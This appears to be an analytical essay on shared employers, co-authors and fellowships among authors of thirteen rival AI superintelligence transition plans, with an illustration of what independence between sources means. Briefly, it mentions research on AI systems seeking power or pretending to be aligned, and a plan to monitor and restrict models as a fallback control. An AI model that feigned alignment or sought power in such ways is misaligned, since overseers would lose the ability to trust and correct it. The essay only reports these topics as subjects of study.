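# Shared authors, employers and reviewers behind rival AI transition plans

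## The rival plans, their authors, and what independence means

A transition plan is a published account of how to get from today's AI to superintelligence without catastrophe, or how to avoid building superintelligence at all. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and several companies are openly trying to build it. Many researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to align such a system, which means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Since 2023, heads of AI companies, people who left those companies, nonprofit researchers and a former chief executive of Google have published conflicting plans. Some authors want a treaty against building superintelligence, while others want the United States to build it first.

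Many of these authors have worked for the same organisations or read each other's drafts. When rivals who recommend opposite things share a premise, readers tend to count each one as a separate confirmation, but together they amount to roughly one if they all picked up the premise at the same organisation.

### Thirteen plans

The sample consists of thirteen plans published between February 2023 and November 2026. Four of them call for a halt.

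Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, and they want an international ban.

MIRI's governance team then drafted the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the US and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The upper threshold is strict. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Nobody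 could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), about $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, since better algorithms could make up for smaller training runs. They think the halt might have to last decades and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, came out in October 2024. It proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for twenty years and use that time to build international institutions and develop a science of intelligence that could make powerful AI controllable. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. *Keep the Future Human* would set the limit earlier, at AI that combines autonomy,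 generality and greater intelligence than people, but would let developers keep building AI that remains a tool.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, produced two of the documents in the sample. The first, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a scenario with specific dates in which an American company automates its own AI research. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It is strictly a forecast rather than a plan, but it is included because most of the same people later wrote a plan that starts from it.

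That plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026. They recommend an international deal under which companies in several countries make their AI research public and scale up slowly together. In their scenario, the deal delays superintelligence until 2040. They would have expected it in 2030 without the deal, according to AI Futures Project's announcement, which called the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

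In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander described how the plan would work. The US and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human minds and use those systems to work on alignment. The plan differs from MIRI's in not simply staying paused, and Alexander gave three reasons for this: arms-control deals tend to collapse, a cheater could use the missing 1.5% of chips to catch up in somewhat more than a decade, and better hardware would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on equipment too modest for an inspector to find. The last problem is one reason MIRI's authors want to restrict research as well, but they judge the alignment problem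 too hard to put on a schedule.

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected the US government to take over the development of superintelligence in a national project, and he argued that it should, to keep a lead over China large enough to leave some time for safety. MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) considered this path unacceptably dangerous. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they wrote that for it to succeed, the US would have to stay ahead, avoid a war over its lead, avoid building a misaligned system in the rush, and keep whoever ran the project from seizing power.

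*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies mainly on deterrence. A state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this threat is meant to restrain every state. The paper also proposes measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to strengthen the US economy and military. Barnett and Scher argued that the arrangement is stable only while states can see into each other's projects and damage them, and that neither condition is sure to last.

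Four plans come from inside the leading AI companies, and all four assume that development continues. The oldest is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed in February 2023. (OpenAI uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, there to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans, while most other people use it to mean roughly human-level AI.) Altman wanted to release increasingly powerful systems so that society could adjust gradually, and he left open the possibility of a coordinated slowdown at critical moments. The sample includes this plan mainly for historical context.

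Altman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safeguards improve. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took the proposal as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That seems too harsh on the principle, but it is fair to the draft, because the limits cannot bind anyone until they have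 a number and someone to check compliance.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out his plan in two essays that count as one entry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turned this plan into principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

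The fourth company plan is technical. Rohin Shah and a large group of colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. They propose training models to be aligned and, as a second line of defence, monitoring and restricting them as if the training had failed.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was also published in April 2025 and serves as a contrast case. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that the idea of "superintelligence" is useful for planning. They recommend making society resilient to accidents and misuse instead of restricting who may have the technology.

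| Path | Plans | What becomes of superintelligence | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; Scher and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*; *Keep the Future Human* | Nobody builds it for decades, or until it is safe | Governments, by treaty and law |
| Negotiated slowdown | AI Futures Project (*AI 2040*) | Companies in several countries approach it together, around 2040 | The US and China first |
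| Government-led race | *Situational Awareness* | The US gets there first | The US government |
| Deterrence | *Superintelligence Strategy* | No state dares to rush for it | Rival great powers |
| Continued development with safeguards | OpenAI (2023); OpenAI (2026); Amodei; Google DeepMind | Companies approach it in steps | Companies, later regulators |
| Forecast only | *AI 2027* | It arrives within a few years | No recommendation |
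| Contrast case | *AI as Normal Technology* | Not a useful target for policy | Ordinary institutions |

Some of these placements are debatable. Amodei wants a form of coordinated slowdown, so he could be placed a few rows higher. He is grouped with the other companies because he rules out a pause and sets no date before which superintelligence must not exist. His case also shows why each row must list documents rather than people. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher named Amodei, based on his earlier writing, as a source for their picture of an American national project, but added that they might have misrepresented the people they were interpreting.

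The thirteen plans in the sample were not chosen at random, so a count of lineages among them does not apply to any wider population. The sample overlaps considerably with a set of competing proposals linked by one rival author. The day after *AI 2040* appeared, Larsen (2026) linked to *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and an essay by Amodei, among others, in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research. Larsen also linked to the White House's AI Action Plan, but the sample contains no government documents.

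### Ties, layers and lineages

Despite their differences, several of these authors describe a similar danger, in which AI learns to do AI research, each generation helps build the next, and progress outpaces the people supervising it. Altman raised the possibility in 2023. Kokotajlo and his co-authors built *AI 2027* around it. Scher and colleagues warn that such a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and Amodei reports that the process has begun. Asking whether these are four separate findings or one shared finding requires some definitions.

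A tie is a documented link between two people or two plans, such as a shared employer, a co-author, or a draft reader (someone a plan's authors thank for commenting on it before publication). The clearest tie in the sample is between the two AI Futures Project documents, which both name Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean as authors.

A layer is the network formed by all ties of one kind, such as employment, training programmes, funding, co-authorship or draft reading. Layers are worth keeping separate because some kinds of tie give people more opportunity to influence each other's thinking. Two people who spent three years on the same research team had plenty of time to absorb each other's habits of thought, whereas a draft reader may have sent one page of objections that the authors ignored. If an analyst pools all the ties, a plan that acknowledges forty readers can look as closely connected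 to them as to its own authors.

A lineage is a group of plans whose assumptions trace to the same people or institutions, so each plan counts as less than one independent source. A lineage is a stronger claim than a tie, because it requires something to have passed along the link. The texts of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* show this happening. In nearly the same words, both defend writing a scenario by comparing it to forecasting a third world war, say the scenario departs even further from past cases than such a war would, and then bring up the US military's exercises over Taiwan. More importantly, *AI 2040* opens with *AI 2027*'s prediction as the problem to be solved.

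A tie between two people is evidence of contact, but it doesn't establish that they agree, much less that either is acting in bad faith. Larsen did research at MIRI before co-writing *AI 2027*, yet he and his co-authors recommend something other than MIRI's halt. He still counts an indefinite halt among the alternatives that might compete with his own plan, and asks someone to work it out in the same detail.

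### Three senses of independence

People who call two sources independent may mean that different people wrote them (separate authorship), that the writers relied on different information (separate evidence), or that one source is no more likely to be wrong when the other is wrong (separate errors).

Suppose two newspapers report that the local mill will close. A different reporter wrote each article, and neither saw the other's copy, so authorship is separate. Before reading either article, a resident thought the mill was as likely to close as to stay open. Each reporter relied on an informant inside the mill and accurately reported what the informant said. Informants of this kind are right four times out of five, whether or not the mill is going to close.

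After one article, the odds of closure are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second reporter had a different informant, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both reporters spoke to the same informant, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The resident could not tell from the bylines whether the reporters shared an informant.

In the next case, each reporter has a separate informant, one with the payroll and the other with the order book. Both informants learned accounting from the same manager, who taught them a bad convention that misleads them both in one case out of ten. Their other errors are unrelated, and each is still right four times in five overall. Both will then be right 71% of the time and both wrong 11% of the time. If all their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 4% of the time. Two matching reports now give odds of 6.4 to 1, or 86%. Each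 independent report multiplies the odds by four, so the pair is worth about 1.3 independent informants, even though they worked from separate papers.

The third sense is the one that matters to a reader deciding how far to trust a shared premise, and authorship and evidence matter because they affect it. Sharing evidence is not a fault in itself, since two authors may cite the same measurement because it is the best available. But if that measurement is wrong, they will both be wrong.

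MIRI's draft treaty and *AI 2040* pass the authorship test because they have no author in common, but the two organisations are less clearly independent in their evidence. Barnett and Scher write that many experts expect the companies to outperform humans at most cognitive tasks within a few years, and one of the two works they cite is by Kokotajlo and colleagues, from 2025. A reader who counted the short timelines at MIRI and the AI Futures Project as two separate sources would therefore partly be counting the same source twice.

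Errors are harder to check. Pollsters and weather forecasters build up a record of misses, which shows whether two of them miss on the same days. The near-term parts of *AI 2027* can be checked in a similar way. But the plans depend on claims that have not yet been tested, such as whether a treaty would hold or whether alignment will keep pace with capability, and some of these can be tested only once. Outsiders therefore have to infer whether the authors' errors are separate by looking at how the authors formed their views, and documented ties are among the few pieces of evidence they can examine.

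### Which ties count

A tie enters the count only if it is public, professional and documented by a primary page.

A link is public if the person or organisation concerned has disclosed it. Professional links include employment, training programmes, grants, co-authorship and draft reading, but not friendships, family, romantic relationships, shared houses or parties, even where a journalist has written about them. Ideas may well spread through these personal links, possibly better than through a fellowship, but nobody can collect them evenly across thirteen sets of authors, and trying would intrude on people who have only published an opinion about policy.

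A primary page is one published by a party to the tie, such as an author list, an acknowledgments section, a biography, a staff page or a funder's record of grants. News reports are useful as leads. Axios' *First look* at *AI 2040*, for instance, correctly identified Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher, but the tie is included here because of the biography that he and his co-authors published with *AI 2027*. Dates also matter, because a job that began after a plan came out cannot have shaped it.

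The rule counts some ties that an author list would miss. Alexander is a listed author of *AI 2027* but not of *AI 2040*, yet his tie to the later plan counts because he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that it includes some of his text. He said he stayed off the list partly to be freer to discuss the plan.

The rule also excludes contacts that certainly took place. The *AI 2027* team had feedback from more than 100 people, and those not named on any page cannot be counted as ties. *AI 2040* drew on conversations with experts at the leading US companies, but its introduction does not identify them. Each missing tie makes the plans look more independent than they are, so a count of lineages under this rule is more likely to be too high than too low. The gaps are also uneven. A nonprofit that thanks every reader by name reveals its connections, while the OpenAI proposal of November 2026 carries the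 byline "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI", in which "OpenAI" could stand for any number of unnamed drafters.

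## Employers that the authors have shared

Past jobs are the easiest ties to trace because most authors list them in a biography. Six of the thirteen plans have a current or former OpenAI employee as an author, and four have a current or former MIRI employee. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are in both groups, so eight plans have a tie to at least one of the two organisations.

A shared employer can mean very little, because two people may have worked there years apart or on teams that never met. Dates and teams matter as much as the names of the organisations. The comparison below covers nine plans: two each from MIRI, the AI Futures Project and OpenAI, and one each from Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Google DeepMind.

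### OpenAI

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and still run it. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories. He became vice president of research and led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models, according to the World Economic Forum's *Dario Amodei*. All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo noted in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for The Information. They still led Anthropic in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026). The other six did not sign Amodei's essays, so they do not add to the count of authors.

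Daniel Kokotajlo was known as a forecaster before he joined OpenAI. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post on how he expected AI to develop over the next five years. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), OpenAI hired him to its policy team in 2022, and he was not free to speculate in public while he worked there. The AI Futures Project describes his job as governance research on scenario planning. He left in 2024, called for more transparency from the top AI companies, and founded the AI Futures Project to write *AI 2027*, the sequel he had promised in 2021.

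Kokotajlo had already published forecasts in scenario form before OpenAI hired him, so he cannot have learned the method behind *AI 2027* there. His two years at the company may still have changed what he expected.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, says on his own site that he worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in mid-2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner had earlier studied economic growth at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. According to the encyclopedia article *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he worked at the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic programme, from February to November 2022 and joined OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI fired him after roughly a year, according to Goldman (2026) in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*. He now runs a hedge fund based on the thesis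 of *Situational Awareness*.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner overlapped at OpenAI for about a year, on different teams. Amodei had left before either arrived.

Jan Leike worked with both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, although he wrote none of the thirteen plans. He and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Amodei had left OpenAI months earlier, so the two became colleagues only when Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024 (MDWiki, *Jan Leike*).

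Leike's current title is less certain. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists him as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team in an undated biography, *Jan Leike*. But Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, called another researcher, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead. Either they share the post or Leike's role has changed.

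### MIRI

Thomas Larsen is the author who links MIRI to the AI Futures Project. According to the AI Futures Project, he did AI safety research at MIRI, founded an advocacy organisation called the Center for AI Policy, and later became the lead author of *AI 2040*. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 and has stayed, so he and Larsen must have overlapped there. Larsen's biography gives no dates, so it is unclear whether he also overlapped with the governance researchers who drafted MIRI's treaty.

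Everyone dies in the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI expect the same outcome if companies carry on as they are. Larsen could have brought this fear from MIRI, but *AI 2027* had four other authors, and Kokotajlo, who oversees the project, had come from OpenAI.

Larsen and his former employer disagree about what to do next. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses to *AI 2040*, including one from Soares. Soares said he agreed with the AI Futures authors on quite a lot, and he called the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen. But he doubted the plan would work as written, because people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hoped, at best, that the attempt would turn up enough bad news to persuade world leaders to shut everything down.

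That objection challenges the central idea of *AI 2040*, which proposes a pause in order to get help with alignment from AI systems. So if Larsen picked up assumptions at MIRI, they are much more about the danger than about how to address it.

### Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Redwood Research

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving. He helped run it until July 2023, according to the notice it published when he left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky, who had once sat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in January 2025, as the company confirmed to Fortune (2025). He now works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous.

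Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that he had joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019. Open Philanthropy's staff page, *Joe Carlsmith*, gives 2018, probably because he first worked there for a three-month trial. He left at the end of October 2025 and started at Anthropic in mid-November. He works there on the constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the company's AI model should behave. Forethought, a research organisation, lists the same job in its undated biography, *Joe Carlsmith*.

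The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford that closed in 2024. Leike held a six-month fellowship there before he joined DeepMind, and he kept a research associate position at FHI while he worked at DeepMind, according to the podcast page *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. None of the plan authors in the table below has a documented job at FHI, so Leike is its only link to the plans.

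Unlike the other three, Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote one of the plans, *AI 2040*. He is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned. *AI 2040* therefore draws on at least two organisations, although only the AI Futures Project published it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt also placed second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest.

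### People and employers

| Person | Plan in the sample | OpenAI | MIRI | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic | Google or DeepMind | Redwood | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | OpenAI (2023, 2026) | 2015 to now | | | | | | |
| Brockman | OpenAI (2026) | 2015 to now | | | | | | |
| Amodei | His 2026 essays | Until 2020 | | | Co-founder, now chief executive | Google Brain, before OpenAI | | |
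| Kokotajlo | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* | 2022 to 2024 | | | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner | *Situational Awareness* | 2023 to 2024 | | | | | | |
| Larsen | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* | | Undated | | | | | |
| Yudkowsky, Soares | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | | Now | | | | | |
| Scher and colleagues | MIRI's draft treaty | | Now | | | | | |
| Greenblatt | *AI 2040* | | | | | | Now | |
| Shah and colleagues | Google DeepMind's plan | | | | | Now | | |
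| Leike | None | 2021 to 2024 | | | 2024 to now | DeepMind, four years to 2021 | | Six-month fellowship, then associate |
| Karnofsky | None | Board member | | Co-founder, until 2024 | 2025 to now | | | |
| Carlsmith | None | | | 2019 to 2025 | 2025 to now | | | |

The table omits authors with no documented job at any of these organisations. Eli Lifland, for instance, worked on Elicit, an AI research assistant, before he joined the AI Futures Project.

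Six plans have at least one author who has worked at OpenAI, and four have at least one who has worked at MIRI. For Google the number is two, through Amodei and the DeepMind authors, or three with Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive. For Anthropic and Redwood it is one each, and for Open Philanthropy and FHI it is zero. These figures are minimums because they include only the current employer of Shah's many co-authors, some of whom surely worked elsewhere first.

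Open Philanthropy's total is zero, which looks wrong to anyone who knows the field. Counting the old jobs of an author's colleagues too would raise it to four. Karnofsky and Carlsmith would link Open Philanthropy to Amodei's essays, and Lukas Finnveden, who moved from Open Philanthropy to Redwood in the summer of 2025, would link it to *AI 2040* through Greenblatt. Karnofsky's seat on the OpenAI board would add both of OpenAI's plans.

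But a rule that loose soon connects almost everything, because large employers have so many former employees. It is better to count only the authors' own jobs. People like Karnofsky may have spread ideas, but their influence needs separate evidence.

### What people can take from a job

Open Philanthropy is the best-documented case of what a workplace can pass on, because Carlsmith described his team's work there in detail. The team investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. An early summary of its topics was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", and it wrote long reports on each. It estimated when transformative AI would arrive and how quickly progress would speed up after that. It also examined whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and how AI systems might seek power or pretend to be aligned.

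Someone who worked at Open Philanthropy for several years would have left with forecasts and a threat model, which is an account of how a technology could cause a catastrophe. Anyone else could have learned much the same from the published reports. The team wrote them so that readers who did not trust its staff could check the reasoning, and Karnofsky summarised many of them in a popular series of essays. Two plans can therefore both rely on this research without having an Open Philanthropy alumnus in common.

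Ideas that began at one employer were sometimes credited to another. Carlsmith mentions research on how a small group might use AI to seize power in a coup. Tom Davidson, one of its authors, moved to Forethought in early 2025 and the research came out there, although much of the early thinking happened at Open Philanthropy. Finnveden likewise published some of his Open Philanthropy work after leaving for Redwood. A reader going by the affiliations on these papers would see two organisations interested in related problems, although much of the thinking began at one.

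Karnofsky took his threat model with him from Open Philanthropy to Carnegie and then to Anthropic, and the subject of his work hardly changed. When he left for Carnegie in 2024, he told Open Philanthropy that he would study which AI capabilities might make a global catastrophe more likely, how to spot them early, and which protective measures would matter. He described this as a continuation of the previous year's work. At Carnegie he wrote about voluntary commitments such as Anthropic's scaling policy, and at Anthropic he helps design that policy, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. His three questions are close to an outline of such a policy.

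A former employer's influence is easier to see in a plan's vocabulary than in its threat model. Aschenbrenner titled one chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) "Superalignment", almost certainly after his old team at OpenAI. In it, he argues that nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI systems much smarter than people.

The idea behind the word is harder to trace. Leike's team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher within four years, meaning an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. *AI 2040* also relies on AI systems to help with alignment, but over a longer period and under a treaty. Kokotajlo was at OpenAI when Leike's team started, so he could well have taken the idea from there. But the idea is fairly obvious, and many researchers could have reached it by themselves. Carlsmith, who had never worked at OpenAI, concluded that unless humanity gets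 lucky, its best hope is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, though he thought this was nowhere near good enough as a plan.

Unpublished results are the hardest to trace, because former employees are usually not allowed to cite them. Aschenbrenner says at the front of his essay that it is based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. If that is right, he did not use OpenAI's secrets. His colleagues there could still have influenced the essay, because a researcher at a leading company gets much of his general knowledge, and presumably some of his gossip, from the people he works with. He also thanks Leike and Sutskever for formative discussions.

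Carlsmith considered the same problem before he started at Anthropic. He expected to see confidential information there, and he agreed to get the company's approval for anything he wrote about his work for it. He could write freely on other subjects as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He also worried that the company might change his views directly, since it could be something of an echo chamber and people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning that they absorb the opinions around them. As precautions, he published his main views before he joined and planned to stay in touch with people who thought differently. He declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because they might turn out to be right.

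### Same employer, opposed plans

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, left in the same year and became well known for fairly similar forecasts. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match human researchers by 2027. He expected hundreds of millions of copies to automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, and he expected some kind of US government project by 2027 or 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarised the later scenario, in which AI agents that write code speed up AI research in 2027, the US government starts to bring the companies under its influence, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

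Their recommendations are nearly opposite. Aschenbrenner wanted American labs locked down so that China could not steal their secrets, and he titled his chapter on the contest "The Free World Must Prevail". Kokotajlo and his co-authors want the US and China to slow down together. They also want the companies to publish their research as a safety measure, which Aschenbrenner treats as a security disaster.

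Their time at OpenAI might explain the shared forecast, but there are other possible explanations. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI progress by 2021. Aschenbrenner extrapolated from public estimates of how fast computing power and algorithms were improving. *AI 2027* came out ten months after *Situational Awareness*, so its authors had time to read it. Working at OpenAI clearly did not lead Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner to agree on what to do about China.

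The *AI 2027* authors worked together for months and published one scenario, but Alexander reported that they did not agree on its dates. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research by AI takes off, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, so the scenario's dates do not reflect the views of most of its five authors.

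People within Anthropic also disagree openly. Amodei rules out a halt, but Carlsmith wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company, including Anthropic, would be allowed to build superintelligence given what anyone currently knows. He supports a global agreement to hold off until people understand much better how to do it safely, and he sees a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He published this before his first day at Anthropic, so it is evidence of the views he arrived with, but not of how working there has affected them. A similar post from him in a few years could help show whether they had changed.

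Hubinger was already on Anthropic's staff when he made a similar admission. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei's essays set out his own plan, which his employees do not necessarily all share.

### Counting only the people who overlapped

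Employers vary greatly in size, and some have grown very quickly. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees in December 2023 and about 3,000 in May 2026, according to Palazzolo. Two people who worked there in 2023 had probably met, but two who work there now may never meet, and two who worked there in different years may have no other connection.

There are three ways to count a shared employer. The loosest count includes any two people who worked at the same organisation, even at different times. A narrower count includes only people who worked there at the same time, and the narrowest includes only people who worked on the same team.

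The nine plans form 36 possible pairs. In three of these, both plans come from the same organisation (MIRI, the AI Futures Project and OpenAI each have two), so they are clearly not independent. In the other 33, the plans come from different organisations.

| Shared employer | Pairs linked, any years | Pairs linked, same years | Pairs linked, same team |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | 10 | 2 |
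| MIRI | 4 | 2, possibly 4 | None documented |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 33 | 18 | 12, possibly 14 | 2 |

More than half of the pairs share an employer if the authors may have worked there at different times. The figure falls to a little over a third if they must have worked there at the same time, and to about 6% if they must have been on the same team.

The OpenAI links between Amodei's essays and *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* and *Situational Awareness* disappear first, because Amodei left before Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner arrived. The Google link also disappears, because Google Brain and DeepMind were separate laboratories until Google merged them in 2023, long after Amodei had left Brain. At MIRI, the two uncertain links are between the draft treaty and the AI Futures plans.

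Of the ten OpenAI links that remain in the second count, eight depend on Altman. This inflates the figure, because a chief executive overlaps with every employee. Six of those eight connect him to Kokotajlo or Aschenbrenner, and a junior researcher might see the head of a large company only at a weekly all-staff meeting. The other two connect him to Amodei, who must have dealt with him regularly as vice president of research. These are the two pairs that also pass the strictest test, if a company's senior management counts as a team.

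By the strictest count, then, Altman and Amodei are the only two authors who have worked together. Their plans are similar in that both want companies to keep developing AI under limits that tighten or loosen with the evidence of safety. But they run rival companies with similar commercial reasons to prefer such a plan, and Amodei's essays came six years after he left OpenAI, so their time as colleagues is probably not the main reason their plans are similar.

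The strictest count also leaves out Leike's ties, because he is not an author. He ran the team that Aschenbrenner worked on, which is a closer relationship than most of those in the table, and he has since gone to work for Amodei. Years before they shared an employer, Leike and Amodei had both worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Leike worked on it at DeepMind, and the World Economic Forum credits Amodei as one of its inventors.

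Ideas can also pass between people who worked at the same company years apart. Aschenbrenner opens his first chapter with a remark that he dates to around 2015 and attributes to Sutskever: "The models, they just want to learn." He got it from a podcast interview in which Amodei, who had worked at OpenAI before him, repeated it. The remark sums up the belief behind the chapter, that AI systems keep improving as developers make them larger, and Amodei did some of the early research on that pattern. Amodei and Aschenbrenner have no tie through OpenAI on either of the stricter counts.

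## Training programmes, workplaces and funders in common

Many people enter this field through a fellowship that pays them to work under someone established for a few months. The same few foundations often pay for the fellowships, the offices and the organisations that later hire the fellows. Newcomers could pick up shared assumptions along the way, but programmes and funders could also choose people who already hold them.

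### How people enter the field

MATS has supported more than 500 AI safety researchers since late 2021. Fellows work with a mentor for ten or twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. In its call for winter 2027, MATS named mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project. Six of the thirteen plans come from those organisations, so fellows can be mentored by colleagues of the people who wrote them. MATS says about 80% of former fellows now work in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team.

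MATS says it wants people whom the usual routes might overlook, including researchers with no machine learning experience, but connections still seem to help. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data, reports that about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, although it added little to predictions of how mentors would later rate the fellow. Reviewers also had a "ToC alignment" score. ToC presumably stands for theory of change, a person's account of how their work will do good, so applicants' opinions probably affected their chances. Homophily, the tendency of people who already agree to seek each other out, may therefore explain much of why MATS fellows share views.

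Fellows gain both skills and contacts. In a 2025 alumni survey reported in *Where do MATS alumni go?*, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. More people mentioned skills than any of the other three benefits, so the unsigned commentary's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more is true only if those three answers are added together. In an earlier survey by MATS, 82% of alumni rated their peers as a major part of the programme's value, and 72% rated mentorship that way. Fellows may pick up as many assumptions from each other as from their mentors.

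The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship for people who want to work on AI policy. Its first cohort, in 2024, had 12 fellows. *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists 27, *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28, and *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers up to 45 places. IAPS looks mainly for good judgement and an aptitude for understanding AI's implications, and it favours applicants who already know the subjects it works on. Fellows spend two weeks together in Washington and ten weeks working with a mentor on a project about a subject such as chip export controls or how to verify an international agreement on AI.

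The fellowship can serve as a trial period for a job. Three of the 12 fellows in 2024 did their projects with The Future Society, another policy organisation, and IAPS reported that all three then took jobs there. Recent cohorts include more people in mid-career. The 2026 fellows include a former senior US Army official, a Marine Corps pilot and a British diplomat, who are less likely than students to base their whole view of AI on a three-month course.

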